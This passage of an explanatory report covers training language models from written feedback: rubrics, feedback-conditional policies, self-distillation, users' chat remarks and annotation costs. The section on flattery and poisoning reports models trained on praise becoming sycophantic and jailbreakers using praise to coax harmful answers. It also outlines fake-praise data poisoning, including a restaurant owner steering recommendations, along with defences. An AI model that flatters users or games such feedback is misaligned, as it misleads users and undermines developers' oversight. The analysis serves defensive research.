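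Wang and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. Because a judge only picks the better of two answers, the researchers ran tournaments between a policy's answers to give each one a score. The policy trained with the new judge won 52% of comparisons with the policy trained without the bonus and lost 39%, averaged over four language model evaluators.

### A rubric for the meeting notice

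A rubric is a list of things to check in an answer, with a weight for each. The remark about B suggests two items, whether the summary gives the right day and whether it is friendly. With w as the weight on the day,

score = w × day + (1 − w) × tone

The remark contains no information about w. It also doesn't specify exactly how friendly each summary is, so suppose A scores 0.2 for tone, and B and C, which have the same greeting, score 0.8.

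| Summary | Right day | Tone | Score with 70% on the day | Score with 30% on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

A ranks above B under the first set of weights and below it under the second. They tie when the day has a weight of 37.5%. A developer who read only the remark could defend either order, since the remark contains one complaint and one compliment.

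On a scale from 0 to 1, the annotator's ratings of 4 for A and 2 for B become 0.75 and 0.25. Both fit the formula exactly when the day has a weight of about 69%. This doesn't prove that 69% is the true weight, because a weight of 75% would fit just as well if A scored 0 for tone and B scored 1. With enough rated answers, the developer can estimate the weights statistically, using the comments to identify the items and the ratings to set the scale.

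C beats A under both sets of weights, and would under any weights that give tone some importance, because the rubric has no item on which A is better. If the annotator also likes A's brevity, the rubric overrates C relative to A, and changing the weights won't fix that. Only another comment, or a rating of C against A, would reveal the missing item.

A weighted sum also lets a good tone make up for a wrong day, which most people who missed the meeting would find unacceptable. The developer could instead give any summary with the wrong day a score of 0, so that B loses to A whatever the weights are.

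### From many comments to a few principles

One comment can support several rules, some much broader than others. "Says Thursday" is useful only for this notice. "Gives the day stated in the source" applies to any summary of a notice. "Gets the facts right" applies to almost everything but gives a model less guidance on what to check. The developer needs many comments to see which version people would endorse.

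*AutoLibra* (2025) automates this step for AI agents, which are programs that take many actions to complete a task. It links each piece of open-ended feedback to the behaviour that prompted it, groups similar behaviours, and writes a definition with examples for each group. A language model can then use the definitions to evaluate new behaviour. The method also checks how much of the original feedback the definitions cover and how much the definitions overlap with each other.

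A rubric drawn from comments omits whatever the comments leave out. A language model classified only 5.9% of the justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference* as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. It could also mean that style affected annotators' choices without appearing in their reasons, as headings seem to have done in PRISM. A policy can also exploit the items that a rubric does include. For example, if the rubric awards points for a friendly tone, a response with three greetings may score higher than a response with one.

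### Learning to write rubrics from human critiques

A single rubric for every task will be vague. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to write a new rubric for each pair of answers, and used the rubrics to train a judge. Of its 60,000 pairs, 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 and included human critiques, while the rest recorded only which answer was chosen.

For the pairs with critiques, a large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each critique into a list of key points that a good comparison should cover. A smaller model learned to produce such lists from the prompt and the two answers, without seeing a critique. A second model learned to check the judge's comparison and mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The judge received a bonus for the right choice, based on

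F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Suppose the list for the meeting pair says that A has the right day, B has the wrong day and B is friendlier. A comparison that covers both days but ignores tone scores 4 / 5, or 0.8. If it also claims that A is friendlier, it scores 4 / 6, or 0.67, so a false statement costs more than silence.

The checks also helped when all of the judge's attempts chose the wrong answer. Normally the judge would learn nothing from these attempts, because they all get the same reward. Instead, it received the points that one attempt had missed or got wrong and tried again, without being told that its choice was wrong. If the new attempt chose the right answer, it replaced the failed one in training.

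The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks for judges built from two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter judge | 12-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the right choice | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| The same, plus overlap with human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| The same, plus learned rubrics | 69.2 | 70.3 |

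As in 2024, models trained to imitate critiques did worse than models trained on choices, though the critique models were trained on only a fifth of the data. The Alibaba team's overlap bonus made almost no difference here. Rubrics added about three points. A policy trained with the 12-billion-parameter rubric judge also did better than one trained with the choice-only judge on three tests of the policies' answers.

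It is less clear that the human critiques caused this gain. When Li and colleagues stopped training the 12-billion-parameter judge's rubric writer after it had learned from the critiques, the judge's average fell to 66.7, slightly below the 67.4 for choices alone. When they used rubrics only on the 12,000 pairs that had critiques, the average was also 67.4. The score improved only when they kept training the rubric writer on which of its rubrics favoured comparisons that reached the right choice, and used rubrics on all 60,000 pairs.

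Li and colleagues also varied the number of critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping the pairs and choices the same. More critiques produced better judges and better rubrics, which is the most direct evidence that the critiques helped. But each critique also added a list of points written by Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the judge, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's ability to judge answers.

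To separate the two, a team could have Qwen3.7-Max write key points for the same 12,000 pairs without the human critiques. If the resulting judge did just as well, the annotators' choices would have been enough, and they could have judged more pairs instead of explaining their choices.

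## Training on comments without a reward score

Reward models, judges and rubrics all reduce a comment to a number before the policy learns from it. One of the rubrics above turned the remark about B into a score of 0.24. But language models can read the remark itself, so several teams have trained policies on the text of comments. Most of these methods still use a score or a correctness label at some stage, and in most experiments a model or a program wrote the feedback.

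### Asking for an answer that earns praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a "feedback-conditional policy", a model that learns to write an answer from both the prompt and the comment the answer received, rather than from the prompt alone. After training, the developer puts praise in place of the comment, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to receive such praise.

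Suppose the starting policy writes only three summaries of the office notice: B (friendly, wrong day), C (friendly, right day) and A (curt, right day). A hurried reader sometimes calls even B "correct and clear". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each summary once we know it received that comment:

P(answer | prompt, comment) = π₀(answer | prompt) × P(comment | prompt, answer) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z is the sum of the products for all the answers.

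| Summary | Probability under the starting policy | Probability of "correct and clear" | Product | Probability given the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

A policy can't apply this formula as it writes, because readers comment only on finished answers. It can learn the same probabilities from examples, though. If the starting policy writes 1,000 summaries and the reader comments on each, about 290 will get "correct and clear", and 180 of those will be copies of C. A model that learns to predict the summary from the prompt and the comment will therefore write C 62% of the time when it sees "correct and clear". The loss is the ordinary one for fine-tuning:

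loss = −ln π(answer | prompt, comment)

Nobody has to decide whether a comment is positive or negative, so mixed remarks like the one about B can be used unchanged. Luo and colleagues also hope that a model can combine what it learns from different comments. Image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean even if such pictures were rare in their training data. Similarly, a policy trained on "correct but curt" and "friendly but wrong" might respond sensibly to "correct and friendly".

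The method still has an implicit score. Luo and colleagues show that the policy in the last column of the table maximizes ln P(praise | prompt, answer) minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Asking for praise is therefore equivalent to optimizing for it, whether or not the answer deserves it.

In a second stage, the policy writes new answers with praise in its prompt, and each answer gets a new comment. The policy then trains on each answer paired with that comment instead of the praise. For example, if the prompt asked for "correct and clear" but the summary got the comment "wrong day", the policy learns to associate that summary with "wrong day".

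Luo and colleagues tested this on mathematics and general reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments. One comparison method was fine-tuning on correct answers only. Another was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and trains the model to favor those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Mathematics, average accuracy | General reasoning, average accuracy |
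|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method did about as well as the best score-based method in each column, since leads of 0.3 points are too small to mean much. The full method also used some scores and labels. For the first stage, the team discarded problems where the model's eight attempts were all right or all wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem. The team also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

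The policy responded strongly to the comment in its prompt. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5% of problems right when the comment was praise and 17.1% when the comment described the answer as incoherent and incomplete. It included code in 74.3% of answers when the comment mentioned superfluous code, compared with 22.7% when the comment was praise. The bad answers in the training data evidently did not stop the policy from writing good ones when it was prompted with praise.

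When the praise mentioned conciseness, answers became shorter over successive rounds and training became unstable, so the team removed comments about length. In the meeting example, that would mean discarding any remark about A being curt.

### Learning from the second attempt

Another way to use a comment is to let the policy try again. If both attempts are rewarded, the policy may learn only to follow comments, which doesn't help a user who wants the right day in the first summary. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to improve the first attempt.

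They call one of them self distillation. The policy writes an answer, reads a comment and writes a second answer, and then trains to produce the second answer from the original prompt alone. This resembles fine-tuning on refinements, except that each second answer has a weight, which is negative if the answer is poor:

weight = reward for the second answer − average reward for the first answers

Suppose the policy writes four summaries and only one has the right day, so the average reward is 0.25. With comments, all four second attempts get the day right, and each has a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. GRPO would normally compare each second attempt with the average of the second attempts, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the comments even though every comment worked.

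The other method, feedback modelling, adds an extra task to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy also learns to predict the comment from the prompt and the answer:

extra loss = −ln π(comment | prompt, answer)

Developers multiply this loss by a constant and subtract it from the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. Predicting a comment such as "wrong day" is useful mainly when success is rare. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a developer needs about 1,000 attempts to get a usable signal from the rewards, but every failed attempt can have an informative comment.

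In the experiments, Qwen3-235B wrote the comments, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for first attempts, made without any comment.

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
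| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on the DAPO problem set | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (scored 1 to 10) | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles and only a few points on mathematics. On Binary Matrix, simply rewarding both attempts produced almost all of the improvement. Language models scored the writing, so those results depend on what kind of writing the models rate highly. Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve a text without changing the model's parameters, scored 8.25 on LitBench, so a team that needs only a few good stories may not need to train a model.

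Song and colleagues also replaced each comment with a sentence saying only that the answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the comments mattered. The comments may have helped partly by passing on the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems. An expert's comments could do the same, but an annotator who can't solve the puzzle would have less knowledge to pass on.

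Predicting comments seems to work only when combined with other training. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their model to write critiques of answers without using a reward, its mathematics average fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They blame the coarse, brief comments, since earlier work had succeeded with detailed ones. Another likely reason is that the model practised criticizing answers instead of writing them. In feedback modelling, the reward continues to train the policy to write answers.

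### Finding the words that a comment is about

A policy can also learn from a comment without writing a second answer. In the method of Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the policy first writes an answer as usual. The developers then put the feedback in the prompt and use the same model to recalculate how likely each word of that answer is. The change gives each word its own weight:

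weight = ln[ P(word | prompt, feedback, words so far) / P(word | prompt, words so far) ]

Suppose the policy gives "Tuesday" in B a probability of 0.6 without the annotator's remark and 0.05 with it. The weight is −2.5, so training makes "Tuesday" much less likely. If the probability of "friendly" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, its weight is +0.2, so training makes it slightly more likely. The policy learns to change the day and keep the greeting, even though the annotator has not marked any passages or given any scores.

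The full method also considers words that the policy could have written, so "Thursday" gains probability although B does not contain it. At each position, the loss measures the distance between the policy's predictions with and without the feedback:

loss = Σ KL( π(· | prompt, words so far) ‖ π(· | prompt, feedback, words so far) )

Training moves the predictions on the left toward those on the right. It holds the predictions on the right fixed during each update because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

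Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 competitive programming problems. A program supplied error messages and failed tests as feedback, plus a working solution if the policy had already found one. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. The team also fine-tuned the model on the successful programs it wrote with the feedback in its prompt, which is close to training on refinements, and it then solved 42.7%. Reassessing the words of the original attempt seems to have been more useful than imitating the rewrite.

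The error messages alone were not enough. In a separate comparison, the policy reached 39.9% with only the program's output as feedback, 42.6% with only its own working solutions, and 48.3% with both. No test can identify a working solution for a notice or an essay, so annotators might have to write one. The earlier experiments on refinements suggest that a person's rewrite might not help the policy as much as its own.

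The method also depends on the policy's ability to interpret the feedback. The method's advantage over GRPO shrank on smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Feedback seems to work best when it closely tracks the steps of the answer. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared three kinds of feedback: a correct-or-incorrect reward, a reference solution, and a step-by-step critique of the policy's own reasoning, written by another model. Critiques beat the reward by 16.11 percentage points and the reference solution by 5.27. They changed the policy's probabilities mainly where its reasoning had gone wrong. A reference solution may take a different route from the start and so discourage steps that were fine. This is another reason to ask annotators where a fault is, even if they can also supply a reference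 solution.

### Learning to use comments in a conversation

Sometimes the user will still be there to comment, and the policy needs to use those comments well. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models for this skill in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on children and means learning how to learn from other people.

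In the training conversations, a student model tried to solve a problem and a teacher model commented on each attempt. The teacher could see the correct answer or the results of software tests, but the student could not. The student received a reward if it solved the problem within four turns, and the reward was smaller the more turns it took. A team that has problems with known answers or software tests doesn't need human comments to train a model this way.

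Cook and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested it on easier problems that a simulated user revealed one piece at a time.

| Training | Whole mathematics problem at once | Mathematics problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| GRPO on single answers | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| GRPO on conversations with a teacher | 94.1% | 69.9% |

Training on conversations helped when the model received information gradually, but made little difference when it had all the information at the start. The skill of using comments also carried over from mathematics to programming. A more capable teacher gave more useful comments during testing, but using one in training made much less difference, so the student could apparently learn how to use comments from a teacher no stronger than itself.

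The trained model still seldom asked questions, so the team added an earlier stage in which the student learned from conversations with useful questions inserted. This made the student more than five times as likely to ask for clarification on the problems given in pieces. In the meeting example, it might ask whether there was a later notice instead of guessing the day.

### What machine-written feedback can show

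None of the experiments so far in this section used comments that people had written.

| Experiment | What wrote the feedback | Where a score or label entered |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Choosing the first-stage answers and the praise |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Rewards for the policy's answers |
| Hübotter and colleagues | A program, plus the policy's own solutions | Deciding which solutions worked |
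| Cook and colleagues | A teacher model with the answer or test results | Reward for solving the problem |

Success with this feedback shows that a policy can learn from plentiful and mostly accurate text, but not that annotators' comments are accurate enough. Most of the tasks also had a checkable answer, so the feedback could identify exactly what had gone wrong. People disagree about tone, and if one annotator calls a summary "too chatty" and another calls it "a bit cold", there is no test to determine which comment is correct.

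Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate ordinary users by writing casual remarks, such as that an answer looked right and was easy to follow. The model trained on these remarks averaged 32.8% on mathematics, compared with 35.3% when trained on careful reviews under the same settings and 27.0% without training. This is encouraging, but GPT-5-nano wrote each casual remark together with a careful review, so the remark could reflect an expert's judgement. A real user who calls a solution easy to follow may not have checked it.

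Machine-written feedback is also much easier to get in bulk. Luo and colleagues' second stage needed a new comment on each of 8,192 answers per round. If annotators spent a minute on each, one round would take about 137 hours of work, and the next round couldn't start until they finished.

Simulated people are an imperfect substitute for real ones, even in research whose purpose is simulation. *UserRL* (2025) reports that models trained with simulated users also did well with real users, but only "in certain evaluations".

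### Remarks people make in ordinary chats

Chatbot users comment on answers without being asked. If a chatbot writes a summary with the wrong day for a meeting, the user may type "No, it moved to Thursday" to get a better one. Developers don't have to pay for these comments, which come from people who wanted the answers.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

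| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt at a request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| The same request again, with nothing new | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

The feedback averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests. It was concentrated in long conversations, where it made up 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn. These figures count clarifications and refined requests as feedback, so some messages may not be complaints about the answer.

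*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found even more feedback in conversations labelled by hand. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. The sample is tiny, and a few long conversations could account for many of the later messages. The categories included rephrasing a request, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for missing information. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.70).

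Finding the feedback automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it labeled as feedback were labeled correctly. Jin and colleagues used a stronger model and different categories, but their percentages may also reflect many labeling mistakes.

A comment typed in the text box that often appears beside a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is attached to a particular answer and a rating, so it is clear what a remark like "wrong day" refers to and whether the user was pleased. But fewer people will probably use the box, because they get nothing immediate for filling it in, while a user who corrects the chatbot in the conversation gets a new summary straight away. A developer who combines the two sources should record where each comment came from.

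### Where training on users' remarks helped and hurt

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint was useful. They took 20,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS (a collection from a website where people compare chatbots) in which a user had complained about an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini was given the old answer and the complaint, and in the other it was given only the original request. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of new answers.

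| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but hurt in every case on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. They left Vicuna with a lower WildBench score than the 26.0 it had before any training.

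This may be because complaints often add new demands. Suppose someone asks for a chart and then says, "Could you label the y-axis?" Most people would welcome a label from the start. But if the second message is "Make it rhyme", a model trained to write the rhyming version from the first message will learn to add things nobody requested. A reward model's scores fit this explanation. For LMSYS conversations, it scored the answers written with the complaint higher in 48% of cases when given the complaint, but in only 19% when given the original request alone. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes could make a model worse at following requests that are already clear.

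Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results by applying self-distillation to users' messages. They used whatever the user typed next as feedback, without sorting complaints from new requests. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no" on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and repeats the instruction. Adding that message to the prompt should make the extra words less likely, so training discourages them. An irrelevant next message should change the probabilities very little, so the model would learn little from it.

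The team trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 exchanges. Real people wrote the feedback, and the training used no reward model, ratings or correctness labels. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.3% to 51.9% for Qwen3-8B. The two Olmo models improved by about one percentage point each. All four models got slightly better at following precise instructions, but Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard mathematics and programming prompts.

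This is the most direct evidence here that a policy can learn from people's own words without a score, but these figures compare each model only with itself before training. To measure what the users' messages contributed, a team could shuffle them between conversations and train again, as in the earlier test with programmers' comments. The users were also responding to answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so a developer who trained on remarks about the policy's own answers might do better.

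Jin and colleagues used users' remarks to write refinements, then trained the policy to prefer each refinement to the original answer. They report that this beat their comparison methods on personalization and following instructions. They used a reward model to discard refinements that scored lower than the original, and found this filtering essential. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they replaced its answers with new ones from a Llama model, so some complaints may describe faults that the new answers didn't have. For reasoning, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but those users were simulated. Their remarks, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", came from a dataset in which people had marked the incorrect steps.

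Users also want different things. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues estimated that 36.0% preferred concise answers and 49.9% preferred expansive ones. Training one policy on all users' comments would push it toward the preferences of the majority, or of the users who complain most. The team therefore added a short description of each user's preferences to the prompt, so the policy could learn to write briefly for some users and at length for others.

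### Flattery and deliberate poisoning

Users praise answers that please them, and those answers may not be accurate. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Training on written praise carries the same risk. If people write "great answer" when a chatbot endorses their business plan, a model trained to get that comment will learn to endorse business plans.

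Corrections can have the same effect. Suppose the chatbot correctly gives the day in the notice as Thursday, and the user replies, "No, it's Tuesday." A policy trained to follow the next message as a reliable guide will learn to write "Tuesday". Checking the user's correction against the notice, as with annotators' comments, would catch the error. Where no source exists, agreement from other users or an annotator offers some protection, though several people can make the same mistake.

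Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets. When they read examples, they saw users praising chatbots for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the chatbot (get around its safety training) and used praise to encourage it. These users probably wanted only to influence the current conversation, but a developer who trained on their praise would teach the model to give harmful answers to other people.

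An attacker could do this on purpose, and the rarity of praise makes it easier. At the rate Jin and colleagues found, about 12,500 of every million user messages contain praise. Adding 12,500 fake messages of praise would increase the total by just over 1%, but half the praise would then be fake. A feedback-conditional policy would learn what a praised answer looks like as much from the attacker as from all other users.

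An attacker who cares about only one subject needs far fewer messages. Suppose 40 users have praised a chatbot's advice on restaurants in a particular town. A restaurant owner could ask for recommendations 60 times, steer the chatbot into naming their restaurant, and praise it each time. The owner would then supply 60% of the praise on that subject, but an average over all subjects would hardly change.

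Limiting how much each account can contribute would stop a careless attacker, but not one with many accounts. Developers can also leave out praise, as Liu and colleagues did in their main experiments, though false corrections would still get through. A more reliable precaution is to have paid annotators judge a sample of answers on each subject from before and after training, without seeing the users' remarks. If the new policy recommends one restaurant far more often than the old one, developers can look up which accounts praised it.

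## Testing whether the comments repaid their cost

An annotator who explains a choice could have used the time to make more choices. A team can find out which is worth more by randomly assigning annotators to two groups and giving each group the same number of paid hours. One group only compares answers, while the other compares answers and comments on them. The team then trains the same starting model on each group's work and has new people compare the two trained models' answers to new prompts, without telling them which model produced which answer. The team needs two groups because explaining a choice can change it, so deleting the second group's comments would not show what those annotators would have chosen without explaining.

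### How long a comment takes

The estimate that language feedback takes about three times as long as a comparison comes from Scheurer and colleagues' work on summaries. Their annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment on a third summary, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal one. These averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes.

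The comparison and the comment together took 244 seconds, four times as long as the comparison alone, because the comment was about a different summary. Explaining a choice between two summaries the annotator has just read should take less time. Typing probably took up little of that time, since the comments averaged 20.4 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people can type in about half a minute. Speaking might have saved 20 seconds per comment.

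Comments can add much less time when annotators spend most of the task reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare long answers to difficult questions about a document. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. Highlighting the passages they liked or disliked and giving reasons increased this by 9%, to 455 seconds. But annotators mostly ticked reasons on a list, and free text was optional.

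Spoken explanations add more work if annotators give them in a separate step. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge pairs of language-model answers, then watch replays of their own sessions and explain their thinking aloud. The researchers put the transcripts into prompts for existing models to predict each person's choices. The transcripts improved predictions more than records of annotators' clicks did. The click records took less effort to collect but often made predictions worse. The researchers did not train a model on the transcripts or compare them with typed comments.

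The time and money spent on the comparison itself also vary widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators rated pairs of 500-word stories on six qualities, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 10 seconds to five minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Experts cost far more, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) values its annotators' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who employed them. At those rates, a comment that takes two extra minutes costs about $4 or $33. A team should therefore time a few dozen of its own items before budgeting.

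### What 100 hours buys

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between cheap preferences and more informative labels. Its budget rule also works for comments. If a bare comparison costs 1 and a commented one costs ρ, a budget of B allows

ρ × commented comparisons + bare comparisons ≤ B

Suppose a comparison takes one minute without a comment and three minutes with one. In 100 hours, annotators can make 6,000 comparisons without comments, 2,000 with comments, or a mix of 3,000 without and 1,000 with.

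This estimate leaves out the work done after a comment is collected. Suppose the comments are spoken, and annotators spend 30 seconds correcting each transcript. A reviewer checks one comment in ten, at three minutes each, and someone else checks one rewritten answer in ten, at one minute each. These steps add an average of 0.9 minutes per comment. If everyone earns $20 an hour, the 3 cents spent per comment on transcription and rewriting software equals the cost of another 0.1 minutes of work. A commented comparison then takes the equivalent of four minutes.

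| Plan | Counting only the annotators' first three minutes | Counting all four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare comparisons only | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Commented comparisons only | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Both | 3,000 bare and 1,000 commented | 2,000 bare and 1,000 commented |

Some of the time a session takes does not grow with the number of items. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), the median session lasted 51.4 minutes with extra questions about what annotators brought to the task and 43.8 minutes without them. Time spent on things other than annotation rose from 7.9 to 18.6 minutes, so a longer session would spread that extra time over more items.

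If each doubling of the number of bare comparisons raises a reward model's accuracy by two percentage points, going from 1,500 comparisons to 6,000 raises it by four. Comments on the 1,500 would then have to raise accuracy by more than four points to be worth their cost.

Comments might be worth the time they take early in a project. *LILO* (2025) uses people's remarks to guide a search for the option they would like best. In its experiments, one message could outperform as many as 8 to 16 comparisons, especially at the start of the search. At that rate, even a comment that took four minutes would be well worth the time. But this result might not carry over to training a language model, which has to apply what it learns to prompts nobody has commented on.

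### Finding out what caused the gain

If the policy trained on comments performs better, the comments may not be the reason. The rewriting model may have improved the answers without using the comments, as partly happened in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment. The team can check by training more versions of the policy on the commented pairs.

| Training data | Number of pairs | What comparing it with the real comments tests |
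|---|---|---|
| Choices with the real comments | 1,500 | |
| The same choices without comments | 1,500 | Whether adding comments helps at all |
| The same choices with shuffled comments | 1,500 | Whether each comment has to match its answer |
| The same choices with machine-written comments | 1,500 | Whether the annotators' own reasons matter |
| The other group's bare choices | 6,000 | Whether comments are a better use of the time |

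The team should shuffle comments only between answers with similar ratings on the same kind of task. Otherwise, praise would often end up beside bad answers, and the shuffled version could do badly for that reason alone. For the machine-written version, the team should give a language model both answers and the annotator's choice, and have it write a reason about as long as the annotator's comment. The same model should do the rewriting in every version that has comments, so that differences in rewriting ability do not affect the result.

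| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Real comments beat all the alternatives | The annotators' reasons are worth their cost | Keep collecting them |
| Real comments beat the same choices alone but lose to the 6,000 | Comments help, but extra choices help more | Ask for comments on a small sample |
| Shuffled comments do as well as real ones | Training does not use what each comment says about its answer | Fix the conversion before buying more comments |
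| Machine-written comments do as well as real ones | The annotators' choices are enough | Have people choose and a model write the reasons |
| The same choices alone do as well as real comments | This way of training gains nothing from the comments | Try another method or stop collecting them for training |

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, full justifications would not have raised the judge's average score above that of choices alone even if they had been free.

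### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the team tests two reward models, each on a different set of 1,000 pairs that people have judged. The model trained on bare choices picks the preferred answer 70% of the time, and the model trained with comments does so 72% of the time. The standard error of the difference, roughly how far it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 0.020

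The two-point gap is therefore about one standard error. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the comments might have lowered accuracy or raised it by more than the four points needed. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. The team would need about 8,100 test pairs for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference at the 5% significance level.

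Published comparisons can be just as uncertain. Scheurer and colleagues trained reward models in three ways on the same 5,000 choices and reported accuracies of 71.8%, 72.6% and 73.4%, each with a standard error of about two points. They used the method that scored highest, but these figures alone do not show that it was better.

Testing both models on the same pairs gives a more precise answer. Some pairs are easy and some are hard, so one model may score higher on a separate test just because its pairs were easier. With shared pairs, this luck affects both models. The comparison then depends only on the pairs where one model is right and the other is wrong. If b is the number that only the comment-trained model gets right, c is the number that only the other gets right, and n is the number of test pairs, the standard error is

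√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose both models are right on 670 pairs and both are wrong on 250. They disagree on the other 80, with the comment-trained model right on 50 and the other model right on 30. Their accuracies are still 72% and 70%, but the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points. Two equally good models would split 80 disagreements at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time.

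Testing both models on the same pairs helps less when they make different mistakes. If they disagreed on 300 pairs, with one model right on 160 and the other on 140, the gap would still be two points, but the standard error would be 1.7 points. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 412 pairs, and using the same pairs would bring no benefit.

These calculations account only for chance in which pairs are in the test. Training also involves random choices, so the same model trained twice on the same data can give different results. The team should therefore train each version several times. It should also compare the policies' answers directly. With 1,000 prompts and no ties, a policy has to win more than about 53% of comparisons before its lead is unlikely to be chance. At a minute per judgement, that test takes about 17 hours, a large addition to a 100-hour project.

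### What similar experiments found

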